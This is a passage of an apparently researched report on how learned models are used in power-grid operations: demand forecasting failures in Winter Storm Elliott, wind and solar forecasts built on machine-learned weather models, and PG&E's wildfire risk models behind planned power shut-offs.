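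How long such an error lasts depends on the model's design. Suppose normal demand is 100,000 MW and a lockdown reduces it to 90,000. A model that uses only the calendar and temperature keeps forecasting 100,000, an error of 11.1 per cent, until someone retrains it. A second model, which gives half its weight to the previous day's demand, makes the same error on the first day and then forecasts 95,000, an error of 5.6 per cent. The error remains at that level because the other half of the forecast is still based on demand before the lockdown.

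Retraining wouldn't immediately solve the problem either, because after a month, lockdown days would make up only about 3 per cent of a three-year training set. Forecasters would have to give recent days extra weight or correct the output by hand, and then undo the change when people went back to work.

### Winter Storm Elliott

The better-documented failure came in December 2022, when an Arctic front crossed the eastern United States just before Christmas. By 23 December the temperature in Chattanooga, Tennessee, had fallen from 49 to 7 degrees Fahrenheit. Several system operators in the Southeast cut off customers to keep the grid stable. The cuts, made at different times, totalled more than 5,400 MW, the largest controlled cut ever recorded in the eastern grid.

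The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) examined 64 demand forecasts in their *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). The forecasts came from eight system operators and covered the peaks of 23 and 24 December at one to four days ahead. Only eight were too high. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was about 11.25 per cent for 23 December and 8.51 per cent for 24 December, whereas many operators normally aim for about 3 per cent or less.

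Those averages include forecasts made four days ahead. Because the forecasts generally improved as the day approached, the averages overstate the error in the forecasts operators had the day before the storm. But the later forecasts were still poor. One operator's day-ahead forecast for 23 December was as much as 11.6 per cent too low, according to the inquiry's presentation, as quoted in Power Magazine.

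PJM's forecasts for the same day improved as the day approached. E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that’s ‘bigger than the weather’* reports that the first, made days ahead, was 14 per cent below the eventual peak. On 22 December PJM's model-based forecast was 124,600 MW, and staff raised it to 127,000 MW. The actual peak was 136,010 MW, so the final forecast was 6.6 per cent too low.

PJM had expected about 158,000 MW of capacity, some 31,000 MW more than its demand forecast. The forecast error alone would have used less than a third of that margin. But between the early morning and 6 p.m. on 23 December, unplanned plant outages in PJM grew from 13,449 to 33,040 MW, an increase more than twice the forecast error. Exports to neighbours also reduced the margin. At one point PJM fell below its requirement of 1,667 MW of synchronised reserve, the fastest-responding kind, but it never had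 to cut off customers.

Across the eastern grid, plant failures were a larger problem than forecast errors. At the worst moment, 90,500 MW of generation was unexpectedly unavailable. Better forecasts would not have kept equipment from freezing, but they might have led operators to schedule more plants in advance. PJM expected a large surplus, so it did not commit plants with long start times or recall any from maintenance. By the evening of 23 December, about 3,000 MW of capacity could not start soon enough to help, and another 1,692 MW was on maintenance that PJM could cancel only with 72 hours' notice. Together, these plants would have covered about half of the forecast error if they had worked.

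FERC and NERC also found that many gas plants could not run because their owners had not arranged fuel before the operator called on them, and by then there was none to buy. Higher forecasts might have led the operator to call on some of these plants earlier, but the inquiry did not estimate how many.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

Errors in weather forecasts were only part of the problem. For the separate Texas grid, ERCOT's *December 2022 Cold Weather Operations Public Report* (2023) describes errors in the predicted timing and intensity of the front. Some eastern operators ran backcasts, rerunning their models after the event with the actual temperatures, and the demand figures were still wrong.

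Most of the operators' models used three years of historical data. One operator had temperatures three standard deviations below its normal December lows, and it had no demand data for such temperatures. The cold also arrived on a holiday weekend. Christmas Eve had last fallen on a Saturday in 2016, outside PJM's three-year training period. Most operators expected the holiday to reduce demand, but this reduction did not occur in the extreme cold.

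Heating may explain some of the rest. Below zero Fahrenheit, homes with heat pumps rely on electric resistance heaters, which use much more power. At minus 10 degrees, these homes can use four times as much electricity per hour as they do at 32 degrees. The one-unit network above would have been wrong in this range because its forecast levels off while actual demand rises faster. This explanation probably applies more to some regions than others, since PJM checked federal heating statistics and found no shift to electric heating large enough to explain its low forecasts.

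FERC and NERC made no finding against machine learning, and this evidence does not amount to one. PJM trained its models on past data, so they count as learned models in the broad sense, but that description fits a simple regression as well as a neural network. TVA's seasonal assessment is a clearer case, though it was separate from the forecasts in the days before the storm. It used 24 regression equations, one for each hour, fitted to three years of data. These equations are a borderline case of machine learning, like the straight line that an engineer fits to demand and temperature.

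### Would older methods have done better?

Defenders of learned models can reply that older statistical methods also failed in the storm, and there is some direct evidence for this. A traditional way to forecast demand is to find a similar day in the records and adjust its figures. Several operators told the inquiry that the combination of a holiday and extreme cold made this especially difficult, since the records contained no similar day.

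The mathematics also partly supports the reply. Any method that depends on past data has to extrapolate when a day is colder than any on record. A straight-line regression continues at the same slope, which is too shallow if resistance heaters switch on. The forecast from a neural network like the one described above levels off. A random forest averages the outcomes of past cases across many decision trees, so it cannot forecast demand higher than any in its training data. In this respect, the straight line is safer than the random forest.

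A proper test would compare the errors of old and new methods on the same days, using the same weather data. The inquiry's averages don't separate operators by method, so they can't show whether learned models did worse or equally well. The reply is a valid defence against singling out machine learning, but it doesn't show that the models are reliable.

An older method such as regression is a poor fallback for a neural network if both learned from the same three years of data, because they are likely to fail on the same day. A useful fallback has to use other information. For its seasonal assessment, TVA applied its equations to hourly temperatures going back to 1960 and estimated a peak of 34,363 MW for an extreme winter, compared with 30,295 MW for a normal one. This still assumes that customers respond to severe cold as they do to moderate cold, but it includes severe cold in the plan.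 FERC and NERC recommended that operators consider a wider range of outcomes several days ahead for demand, plant failures and fuel.

### What people still change by hand

Human forecasters still correct the models every day. At PJM, support staff compare recent errors with what they know about how each model usually performs, then recommend adjustments and agree on them with the dispatchers. The dispatchers can change the forecast throughout their shift. At least two days before a holiday, staff start by checking the models' errors on the same holiday in earlier years. Khotanzad and colleagues also treated holidays separately in 1998. Their program first estimated the holiday's peak demand, then reshaped the neural network's forecast to fit it.

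During the storm these corrections had mixed results. Staff were right to add 2,400 MW to the forecast for 23 December, but they added too little. On the morning of 23 December, demand was running below that forecast, and staff concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would still be doing so on 24 December. Demand then climbed all afternoon as the cold arrived. The preliminary forecast for 24 December was a peak of 124,000 MW, and the actual peak was about 136,000 MW. PJM's forecasts for this season had more often been too high, and staff had improved their procedures to correct for that. This experience misled them, as three years of data had misled the models.

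LG&E/KU in Kentucky and Santee Cooper in South Carolina added an extra amount, called an "adder", to their forecasts to allow for error, and they had the lowest MAPE of the eight operators for 24 December. Two utilities on one day are thin evidence, and an adder will always look good when the other forecasts are too low. On a normal day, it leads operators to commit plants they don't need. An operator could limit the cost by using an adder only when the forecast temperature is outside the range of the training data, which software can check automatically. Santee Cooper is now adopting AI forecasting tools, but whether it keeps the adder may matter more in the next such storm than which model it buys.

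### New demand from data centres

Data centres could make demand easier or harder to forecast. PJM's fact sheet on forecasting describes large ones as highly automated, with predictable patterns of use. A site that draws the same power day and night is simple to forecast once it is running. It can also lower the percentage error without helping the operator. If a system with a 100,000 MW peak and a typical error of 2,000 MW gains 10,000 MW of perfectly steady demand, its error falls from 2% of peak to about 1.8%, but the operator still needs 2,000 MW to cover that error.

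Flexible sites are harder to forecast because some reduce their use when power is expensive, so a forecast of their demand depends partly on a forecast of prices. If 10,000 MW of such demand fell by 30 per cent during a price spike, a forecast that missed the cutback would be 3,000 MW too high. ERCOT built its separate tool for large flexible loads, and it lists forecasting how customers respond to prices as a further use for machine learning. These facts don't show how much flexible sites affect forecast accuracy. Measuring that would require comparing forecast errors before and after the sites connected, with allowance for changes in the weather.

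New connections cause a different kind of error. A site that starts drawing 1,000 MW on Monday adds 1 per cent to the demand of a 100,000 MW system, but the past three years of data used to fit the model don't include that load. The forecast will improve within a few days as recent demand data comes in. For the first day, someone has to give the forecaster the date from the utility's connection schedule and add the megawatts by hand.

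## Wind, solar and weather forecasts bought from outside

Demand forecasts depend on weather forecasts, which system operators such as PJM generally get from outside providers. Many operators also buy forecasts of how much power wind and solar farms will produce. An operator may test such a forecast carefully when it signs the contract, but the vendor and the weather centre behind it can later change their methods and leave the operator depending on a learned model it never chose.

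### From the weather centre to the control room

Wind and solar forecasting usually involves three organisations. A weather centre, such as the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), predicts wind, cloud and temperature worldwide. A specialist vendor uses that forecast to predict each wind or solar farm's output in megawatts. The system operator subtracts the total from forecast demand to find how much other plants must supply, then uses the result to schedule those plants and set reserves.

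Suppose demand will peak at 30,000 MW, and the vendor forecasts 8,000 MW of wind and 2,000 MW of solar power. The operator schedules other plants to produce the remaining 20,000 MW. If the wind farms produce only 6,500 MW, the 1,500 MW shortfall is larger than the 1,200 MW reserve in the first evening-peak example, even though the demand forecast was perfect.

A few suppliers serve many customers. More than 800 companies bought licences for ECMWF data in 2024, and energy companies held nearly half of those licences, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Drives Weather Data Demand Surge for Europe's Top Forecaster* (2025). The German vendor emsys forecasts output for about a terawatt (a million megawatts) of wind and solar capacity, its meteorologist Lars Rohwer told an industry workshop in June 2026.

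### Turning weather into megawatts

A wind turbine's power curve gives its output at each wind speed. A typical turbine produces nothing below about 3 metres per second. Output then climbs steeply, because the power in moving air grows with the cube of its speed, and reaches the turbine's maximum at perhaps 12 metres per second. Above about 25 the turbine shuts down to protect itself. For the climbing part, a simple formula is

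*P* = *C* × (*v*³ − 3³) / (12³ − 3³)

where *C* is the capacity and *v* the wind speed in metres per second. With 1,000 MW of capacity, the formula gives 285 MW at 8 metres per second and 413 MW at 9. A forecast of 8 when the actual speed is 9 is therefore 11 per cent too low for wind and 31 per cent too low for power. Near the shutdown speed the error can be total: a forecast of 24 metres per second means full output, and an actual speed of 26 means none.

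*GenCast* (2023), a paper on a Google DeepMind weather model, used this method in a simplified experiment. The researchers converted forecast wind speeds at 5,344 wind farms to power using one idealised curve, multiplied by each farm's capacity and added up the results by region. Real farms depart from the ideal curve because turbines block one another's wind, blades ice up and machines break down. Vendors therefore fit corrections to each farm's records.

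*Using AI for Operational Forecast Production* (Rohwer, 2026) describes a correction that starts with a forecast from a physics-based weather model. The software finds comparable past days, measures how far off their forecasts were, and adjusts the new forecast accordingly. If output on those days averaged 6 per cent below forecast, the software would lower the new figure by about 6 per cent. Rohwer reported excellent results for solar farms in parts of California, though from only a few forecast points. An engineer can look up the past days behind an adjustment, which fits emsys's stated preference for explainable AI over a black box.

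Corrections also have to account for factors other than the weather, such as power prices. On Friday 12 June 2026, German power prices for the next day were negative from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m., and fell to −€45.87 per megawatt-hour in the early afternoon. Wind-farm owners who would have to pay to deliver power may stop their turbines, so output can drop even when the wind is strong. Rohwer said traditional methods often forecast such days badly, and emsys uses machine learning to take more factors into account. This kind of correction can become less accurate when market rules change, even if the weather forecast is as accurate as before.

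### Solar power over the next few hours

Solar output over the next few hours depends largely on clouds already visible in satellite images. The simplest forecasting method compares two successive images to work out how the clouds are moving, then extends that motion forward. A cloud bank 60 km away that moves at 30 km an hour will arrive in about two hours. Conventional weather forecasts, which update only every few hours, can miss it. A neural network trained on past images and solar output can also learn patterns in how clouds grow and break up. NESO's *Innovation in Action* explains that such a model can train on the whole area in the images, including places without solar panels, and can predict the next few images as well as solar output.

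Great Britain's system operator, NESO, has to estimate solar output on local networks. It developed a forecast of that output with Open Climate Fix, a non-profit company, in a project that began in September 2021. NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), the project's closing report, lists four main inputs: Met Office weather forecasts, satellite images, live readings from individual solar systems, and estimates of solar output at each point where the national grid supplies a local network. The developers later added ECMWF forecasts.

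The service, called Quartz Solar, uses two learned models. PVNet, a neural network developed from an image-recognition design, forecasts the first six hours. A model built from decision trees predicts the national total directly beyond eight hours, and the service blends the two forecasts between six and eight hours. Forecasts extend to 36 hours and include a range of likely outcomes.

In an early test, the developers trained models on data from 2020 and tried them on 2021. For forecasts up to two hours ahead, the average error was 233 MW, against 650 MW for NESO's existing forecast. The claim that the new forecast is 2.8 times better comes from this test. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) applies the same figure to the live service, but the gain was smaller in NESO's later comparison, where errors were 38 and 39 per cent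 lower than those of two forecasts then in use. That makes the new forecast about 1.6 times better, and it has improved further since. Errors of 1,000 MW occurred on 5 per cent of days, down from 23 per cent with one of the older forecasts. This reduction probably matters more for setting reserves than the lower average error does. All these figures come from NESO and its supplier.

A first version of the forecast reached NESO's control room in December 2022, and engineers consulted it on a large screen for more than two years. In November 2025 Open Climate Fix announced that the forecast was part of daily operations, from day-ahead scheduling to real-time control. Engineers now use it directly, and it also feeds into NESO's demand forecast, whose error it reduced by 8 per cent.

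The solar forecast has a third use in Dynamic Reserve Setting, a separate machine-learning tool that recommends how much reserve to hold. Because one learned model supplies another, NESO needed to test them together, and it developed a process for measuring how a new forecast changes the recommended reserve and the risk of holding too little. According to its *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs*, NESO planned to run the tool alongside the existing one for up to a year before relying on it. Reruns of past days suggested that the better solar forecast could cut reserves by up to 96 MW in each half-hour. NESO values this at up to £30 million a year, whereas Open Climate Fix writes "at least £30 million". NESO's wording fits the evidence better, because 96 MW is the upper end of the estimated reduction.

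The closing report also describes difficulties. Small pieces of code broke on a leap day, and one bug gave different results depending on how many processors the computer used. High turnover in NESO's forecasting team made communication harder. Turnover is also a risk in itself, because the people who know how a model usually behaves are the most likely to notice when it goes wrong. The service was available more than 99.5 per cent of the time, a standard that permits almost 44 hours of outage a year. NESO could use its older forecasts during those hours if it keeps them running.

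NESO chose Quartz Solar and vetted it by comparing it with the old forecast and monitoring it for years. But NESO has no control over how the Met Office and ECMWF make the weather forecasts the model uses.

### Weather centres adopt machine learning

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves equations for air movement, heat and moisture in short time steps, 450 seconds in ECMWF's case. A machine-learned weather model replaces the equations with a neural network, which takes the current state of the atmosphere and outputs the state some hours later, often six. That output becomes the input for the next step, and 40 six-hour steps make a ten-day forecast. The network's weights come from training on decades of past weather.

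ECMWF put its machine-learned model, the AIFS, into operational use on 25 February 2025, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026). On 1 July 2025 it added an ensemble version, which makes 51 forecasts to show the range of possible weather. The US weather agency, NOAA, followed in December 2025 with a single forecast, an ensemble, and a hybrid that combines machine-learned and physics-based forecasts. For the single forecast, NOAA fine-tuned a Google DeepMind model, meaning it trained the model further on other data. Both organisations still run their physics-based models.

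The new models score better on average. Akemi Narindal-Aoki, of the weather-data company Meteomatics, quotes ECMWF as saying that its machine-learning ensemble beats leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 per cent. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), NOAA's machine-learning ensemble gives useful forecasts 18 to 24 hours further ahead than its traditional one, and the hybrid of the two outperformed both in initial tests.

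*WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), a project that the World Meteorological Organization supports, made a broader comparison using ten-day forecasts from 122 starting dates in 2024. For temperature about five and a half kilometres up, learned models built on the design of Google DeepMind's GraphCast had errors similar to those of ECMWF's physics-based model, the best of its kind. ECMWF's own learned model had smaller errors than either.

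But all the learned models produced forecasts that were too smooth. Training usually minimises squared error, which penalises a misplaced band of strong wind twice, once where the model put it and once where it blew. A blurred forecast avoids part of that penalty. The Chinese weather service's model had the lowest errors after the seventh day because its forecasts left out features that are hard to predict.

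Smoothing matters for wind power because the power curve is not a straight line. If a region has 1,000 MW of wind capacity, and half of it gets winds of 6 metres per second and the other half 10, the formula above gives 342 MW. A smoothed forecast of 8 everywhere gives 285 MW, which is 17 per cent too low even though the average wind speed is right. A vendor's correction can remove much of this bias over a year, but it can't restore the timing of sudden rises and falls that the weather forecast has smoothed out.

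### Record heat, cold and wind

Grid operators depend on forecasts most in severe weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast and two Chinese models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They looked for places and times in 2020 when the weather broke the local record for that month from 1979 to 2017, the years on which the models had trained. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them at neighbouring points during the same event.

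On ordinary days, the learned models beat ECMWF's physics-based model for wind at nearly all forecast lengths, and most of them beat it for temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the physics-based model was better at almost every forecast length. Its lead was largest in the first few days, when operators are deciding which plants to run. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft limit at each location. Results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

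The learned models forecast record cold as too mild and record winds as too weak, and both errors are bad for a grid. A demand model that used their temperatures would tend to forecast too little heating, and in a storm like Elliott this would add to the demand model's own error. If the forecast is for wind of 23 metres per second and the wind reaches 27, the vendor predicts full output from turbines that have shut down.

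The study did not test the AIFS or NOAA's models. NOAA's single forecast uses GraphCast's design, so it may well share the weakness. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) tested ten learned models, including the AIFS, with extreme cases such as the 2021 Texas freeze and Winter Storm Elliott. They too found that the models underestimated extremes more as the weather became more unusual. Zhang's team is now testing newer models that produce a range of outcomes, according to Physics World, and those could do better.

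### What the vendors use, and what customers know

Some vendors already sell machine-learned weather forecasts, and those that advertise them label them clearly. Meteomatics offers ECMWF's learned ensemble by name, and the Canadian company Pelmorex uses ECMWF's AIFS model in forecasts it markets to wind, solar and hydropower producers. Other companies have been testing learned forecasts, including Solcast, a solar forecasting company that found the AIFS competitive in an early trial (Solcast, 2025).

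Vendors also have practical reasons to wait before adopting learned weather models. In June 2026 emsys was still evaluating them, and Rohwer said they lacked relevant variables and enough detail in time and space. The AIFS does include solar radiation and wind speed at 100 metres, both useful for energy forecasts. But its ensemble gives values only every six hours, on a grid of about 31 km. Solar output can fall from its peak to almost nothing between noon and 6 p.m., and the vendor would have to estimate the values for the hours between.

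These examples show that learned weather models have reached the energy market, but not how many grid operators receive forecasts from them. Companies that sell weather data have a reason to name the model, because it attracts buyers. A company that sells forecasts of power output can add a new weather source without changing the format of the hourly figures its customers receive. The contract determines whether it must tell them.

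A change at the weather centre can affect a purchased forecast even when the vendor changes nothing. Most machine-learned weather models start from an analysis, which is a physics-based system's best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, describes tests that ECMWF ran before upgrading its physics-based system. When the existing version of the AIFS, ECMWF's machine-learned model, used the new analysis, its errors in surface temperature rose by up to 20 per cent. ECMWF avoided the problem in its own forecasts by retraining the AIFS and switching to the new versions of both systems on 12 May 2026.

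ECMWF publishes the AIFS for anyone to run, and a vendor that kept running the old version on the new analysis would probably have seen larger errors, even with no change to its own software. On the day of the upgrade, ECMWF also stopped running GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two other experimental models, so anyone relying on those forecasts needed a replacement. ECMWF had announced the upgrade and offered test data in advance, but its notices go to its own users. A grid operator that buys forecasts from a vendor would hear of the change only if the vendor passed the news on.

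### When two forecasts share an error

Buying from two vendors is a sensible precaution, but it helps much less if both use the same weather forecast. Suppose each vendor's forecast has a typical error of *s*, measured as a standard deviation, and neither is too high or too low on average. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together in proportion. Then

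typical error of the average = *s* × √((1 + *r*)/2)

typical gap between the two forecasts = *s* × √(2(1 − *r*))

For *s* = 1,000 MW, the results are:

| Correlation of errors | Typical error of the average | Typical gap between the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 707 MW | 1,414 MW |
| 0.6 | 894 MW | 894 MW |
| 0.9 | 975 MW | 447 MW |

The second forecast cuts the error by 29 per cent at a correlation of 0, but by less than 3 per cent at 0.9. Adding more vendors at that correlation would hardly help, because the error of the average could never fall below 949 MW. The last column shows that highly correlated forecasts agree closely. An operator could take this agreement as a sign of confidence and hold less reserve, even when both forecasts are wrong by the same amount.

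The 0.9 is an assumption for two vendors that use the same weather forecast. Some evidence suggests that errors overlap less, but still substantially, when the learned weather models are different. Garg and colleagues found that their ten models shared about half of their error variance after one day and about 60 per cent after five. They measured pressure patterns high in the atmosphere and started every model from the same data, so the figure for two vendors' megawatt forecasts could be quite different. Zhang and colleagues found that learned models also tend to go wrong on the same record-breaking events.

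Shared training data and design probably explain part of this. Of the six learned models from weather centres in the comparison by McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues, five were trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Four were trained further on ECMWF's analyses, and three used GraphCast's design. Two vendors could therefore buy from different weather centres and still get closely related forecasts.

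Vendors could share errors before machine learning, since two of them could buy the same physics-based forecast. *Uncertainty of short-term Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) observed that wind forecasters often had only one set of weather forecasts. Learned models can reduce the problem if vendors add them to physics-based ones. The success of NOAA's hybrid suggests that the two kinds make partly different errors. The risk grows if vendors drop the physics-based forecast because the learned one scores better on average. They would then lose the forecast that did better on record-breaking days.

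An operator can check for shared error by asking each vendor which weather models it uses, and by comparing the vendors' past errors hour by hour. The second check works even if a vendor won't disclose its methods. EPRI's *Load Forecasting Initiative* describes an EPRI trial in which nine commercial vendors submitted forecasts for four solar sites over three months. Their accuracy varied widely, and the same records could show which vendors tend to be wrong together. Three months may not include a record-breaking day, so the operator would also need to ask vendors for the forecasts they issued before past storms and cold snaps.

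## Wildfire risk models and planned power shut-offs

Weather forecasts can also lead a utility to cut customers' power on purpose. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern and central California, turns off power lines when dry, windy weather could cause them to start a wildfire. Machine learning models strongly influence which lines it turns off.

Most of PG&E's lines in fire-prone areas run overhead. A strong wind can blow a branch onto a wire, swing two wires together or bring down a pole. The current then arcs, and sparks or molten metal can land in dry grass and start a fire, which the wind spreads. Protection relays respond only after a fault has begun, when sparks may already have fallen. In a planned shut-off, which California calls a Public Safety Power Shutoff, the company disconnects the line before the wind can cause a fault. Once the wind drops, crews inspect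 the line and restore power.

Leaving the power on and shutting it off can both kill people. In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a PG&E transmission line and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The City of San Rafael's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Guidelines* (2019) list the dangers of a shut-off, including a possible risk to life for residents on medical life support. Traffic signals, phone towers, fuel pumps and the emergency dispatch centre may also fail if they have no backup supply. Shut-offs left nearly 70,000 PG&E customers without power in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Nearly 70,000 PG&E customers lose power across California amid fire concerns* (2026).

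### From a forecast to a score

PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026) explains the method behind a shut-off on 15 July 2026. PG&E divides its territory into cells of 0.7 square kilometres and checks the forecast for each one against minimum conditions:

- sustained wind above 19 miles an hour
- relative humidity below 30 per cent
- moisture below 9 per cent in small dead branches and below 12 per cent in thicker ones
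- a satellite measure of green vegetation below 0.36
- a probability above 0.20 that a fire, once started, would become catastrophic

PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Annex to the CERP Version 9.0*, its written procedure from 2024, requires a cell to meet all of these conditions before the company considers a shut-off there. The last condition comes from a learned model, so machine learning affects even this first filter.

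For cells that pass, PG&E uses three learned models and a simulation.

| Part | What it estimates | Learned? | Where its behaviour comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage model | Chance of an outage in a given place and hour | Yes | Every hour since 2008, including about 650,000 outages |
| Ignition model | Chance that an outage starts a fire | Yes | All outages since 2015, and whether each started a fire |
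| Fire Potential Index | Chance that a fire becomes large or catastrophic | Yes | More than 30 years of weather and vegetation data, with satellite detections of fires |
| Fire-spread simulation | Speed and flame length of a fire | Mostly not | Equations based on laboratory fires |

The outage model uses wind, temperature, rain, the age of the poles, the height of nearby trees and each location's past outages. The ignition model relies more on how dry the air and vegetation are. PG&E retrains both every year and gives recent years more weight, so that tree-cutting and stronger equipment gradually lower the estimates. The utility developed the Fire Potential Index with several outside partners, including San Jose State University, according to T&D World. The company Technosylva provides the simulation.

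PG&E combines the three learned models by multiplication:

*P*(ignition) = *P*(outage) × *P*(ignition, given an outage)

score = *P*(ignition) × *P*(catastrophic fire, given an ignition) / *M*

*M* adjusts for known hazards, such as a dangerous tree that an inspector has reported but nobody has removed. PG&E intends it to raise the score in such places, so *M* must be less than 1 there. A score above 6 meets the criterion for a shut-off. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the threshold must be on another scale, which the July report does not explain.

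This example uses invented probabilities and an invented scale, on which 1 means one chance in 100,000. Suppose the chance of an outage in one cell during one hour is 1 per cent, the chance that an outage starts a fire is 2 per cent, and the chance that the fire becomes catastrophic is 25 per cent. The product is 5 in 100,000, a score of 5, so the cell stays below the threshold. If the cell contains a reported hazard and *M* is 0.8, the score rises to 6.25 and crosses the threshold. A stronger wind that doubled the chance of an outage would raise the score to 10 even without the hazard.

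Multiplication also compounds errors. If each of the three probabilities is 20 per cent too low, the score is 49 per cent too low, so a score that should be 10 comes out as 5.1.

A cell can also qualify without a high score. PG&E considers a shut-off if simulated flames exceed 10 feet and advance faster than about 0.4 miles an hour, even where the line is unlikely to fail. This rule covers accidents that are hard to predict, such as an animal touching a wire. PG&E may also include a cell because of unrepaired hazards. To avoid shut-offs over tiny areas, it requires more than 140 qualifying cells, or about 98 square kilometres.

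PG&E developed these values by testing possible criteria on 31 years of reconstructed weather. For the minimum conditions, it also studied how different limits would change the number of shut-offs and customers affected. A model can estimate the chance of a fire, but the values also reflect a policy choice about how many outages to accept to avoid one.

### The shut-off of July 2026

Until 13 July, PG&E's meteorologists were mainly concerned about dry thunderstorms. The wind was coming off the ocean, and ocean wind is usually moist and rarely leads to a shut-off. New forecasts then showed stronger and drier wind. PG&E opened its emergency centre at 6 a.m. on 14 July and approved the shut-off at 12.30 p.m. the next day.

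PG&E cut power to 5,186 customers in eight counties, including 129 critical facilities and 151 customers in the Medical Baseline programme, which serves people who depend on electricity for medical reasons. The company says that temporary generators, switching and other measures spared about 22,800 more customers. One was a wheelchair user in Lockwood who kept large animals and could not easily have left home.

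State guidelines call for notice to emergency services and other public safety partners 48 to 72 hours ahead, but PG&E missed that window because the forecast changed late. Sixteen of the customers it cut off received no notice. A person who uses a breathing machine may need a day to borrow a battery or arrange to stay elsewhere, so even a correct forecast may not help much if it comes late.

Gusts near the lines reached 55 miles an hour. When the wind dropped the next morning, crews inspected the lines and found no damage and no branches or other hazards that could have started a fire. PG&E restored power to everyone within 24 hours of declaring the weather safe.

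### What people decide

About 12 hours before a planned shut-off, the meteorologists start to rely on live observations from weather stations and cameras rather than forecasts. They can also send observers to report flying debris, broken branches and swinging wires, and they join daily calls with federal forecasters. In July the National Weather Service's Los Angeles office issued a warning of critical fire weather for part of the area, while its Hanford and Monterey offices decided not to issue one. A lead meteorologist summarises this information for the Officer-in-Charge, a senior manager who makes the final decision.

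For each circuit, PG&E also shows the officer the estimated harm of a wildfire divided by the estimated harm of the outage. A ratio above 1 favours a shut-off. The wildfire estimate includes deaths and burned buildings, while the outage estimate includes deaths, lost service and cost, with extra weight for medical and other critical customers. PG&E uses earlier events, including the 2003 blackout in New York, to estimate deaths per million customer-minutes without power. In July, all 24 local circuits under consideration had ratios above 1.

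The ratio may favour shut-offs too strongly. The calculation uses a worst case, according to PG&E's procedure, and the inputs listed in the July report do not include the probability that a line starts a fire. In an invented example, a fire would cost $400 million and a shut-off $2 million, giving a ratio of 200. If the chance of the fire were one in 1,000, the expected loss would be $400,000 and the ratio would fall to 0.2. The full method, which PG&E describes in separate filings, may account for this probability. PG&E also warns that the ratio may be too low, because the simulation covers only eight hours and a fire can burn for much longer. The lead meteorologist may therefore recommend a shut-off even when the ratio is below 1.

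### Approval with a strong default

Formally this is approval use, but the written criteria make agreeing with the models easier than overruling them. In its diagram of the process, PG&E writes that if any one of the three criteria is met, "we turn off power for safety", but the text beside it says that no single threshold requires a shut-off. Under the 2024 procedure, the models are "the main drivers" of the decision, but the Officer-in-Charge makes the final decision.

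An officer who follows the criteria can cite the procedure if the wind turns out to be harmless, while one who wrongly overrules them may have to explain a fatal fire. Most people in that position would need a very good reason to leave the power on, so officers can end up routinely following an advisory threshold even though they have the authority to refuse.

PG&E does not carry out every shut-off it prepares. In July its plan covered 24 local circuits, and it turned off 16. In October 2022 it prepared for a windstorm but cut nobody off, according to its list of past events. Neither case proves that a person overruled the models, because the forecast may have become milder, which would have lowered the scores. PG&E already files a spreadsheet of the factors it considered for each circuit. If it added the final score and the officer's decision, the state could count how often the two differed,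 and in which direction.

A threshold also discards information. The staff draft of the Wildfire Safety Advisory Board's *Consideration of Extremes in Utility Risk Models* (2026) notes that once a score exceeds the threshold, how far it exceeds it may not affect the decision. An officer who saw only a list of qualifying circuits could not tell a score of 6.1 from one of 60. Showing the scores would help the officer find the circuits near the threshold, where local knowledge is most likely to improve the decision.

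All of this is consistent with the narrow form of the exclusion assumption, which covers only protective functions. Yet these models help determine whether thousands of people have electricity, and people can die if the power is shut off unnecessarily or if it is left on and a line starts a fire.

### Why the models are hard to test

A demand forecaster can check a forecast the next day, but PG&E cannot check whether a shut-off was needed, because nobody sees what would have happened with the power on. The best available evidence is the damage that crews find afterwards. In August 2021, PG&E cut off about 50,000 customers, and crews who patrolled 3,200 miles of line found at least four problems that could have sparked a fire, according to PG&E's *PSPS Update* (2021). PG&E says that after each shut-off it simulates the fires that such damage could have caused.

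These checks are useful but incomplete. A branch on a wire shows that a fault was likely, but the simulation must start from the assumption that the fault would have caused a fire. Finding no damage, as in July, does not show that the shut-off was a mistake either. On the invented scale above, if 140 cells stay exactly at the threshold for 10 hours, the expected number of catastrophic fires is 140 × 10 × 6/100,000 = 0.084, or about one for every 12 such shut-offs. PG&E lists only four shut-offs for 2025 and five for 2024, so telling a good threshold from one that is much too cautious could take years of results.

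Shut-offs also limit the data available to train the ignition model. PG&E is most likely to turn off the power during the most dangerous hours, so later versions of the model are trained on fewer faults on live lines in extreme wind. Unless the developers correct for the missing cases, the model may come to underestimate the danger that led to the shut-offs.

PG&E reported no catastrophic fires from its equipment in 2025 and 57 reportable ignitions in high-risk districts, the fewest on record. It is unclear how much the models contributed, because over the same period PG&E also trimmed or removed trees, strengthened lines and used sensitive relay settings that cut power within a tenth of a second of detecting a problem. Any of these could explain much of the improvement.

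The company can still test the models on old data. It says it tested its criteria rigorously against decades of weather, but the July report gives no rate of missed fires or unnecessary shut-offs. For a convincing test, the company would train the models on earlier years, run them on later storms from before shut-offs began, and publish how many damaging fires they would have caught and how many customers would have lost power.

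### What the state reviewed

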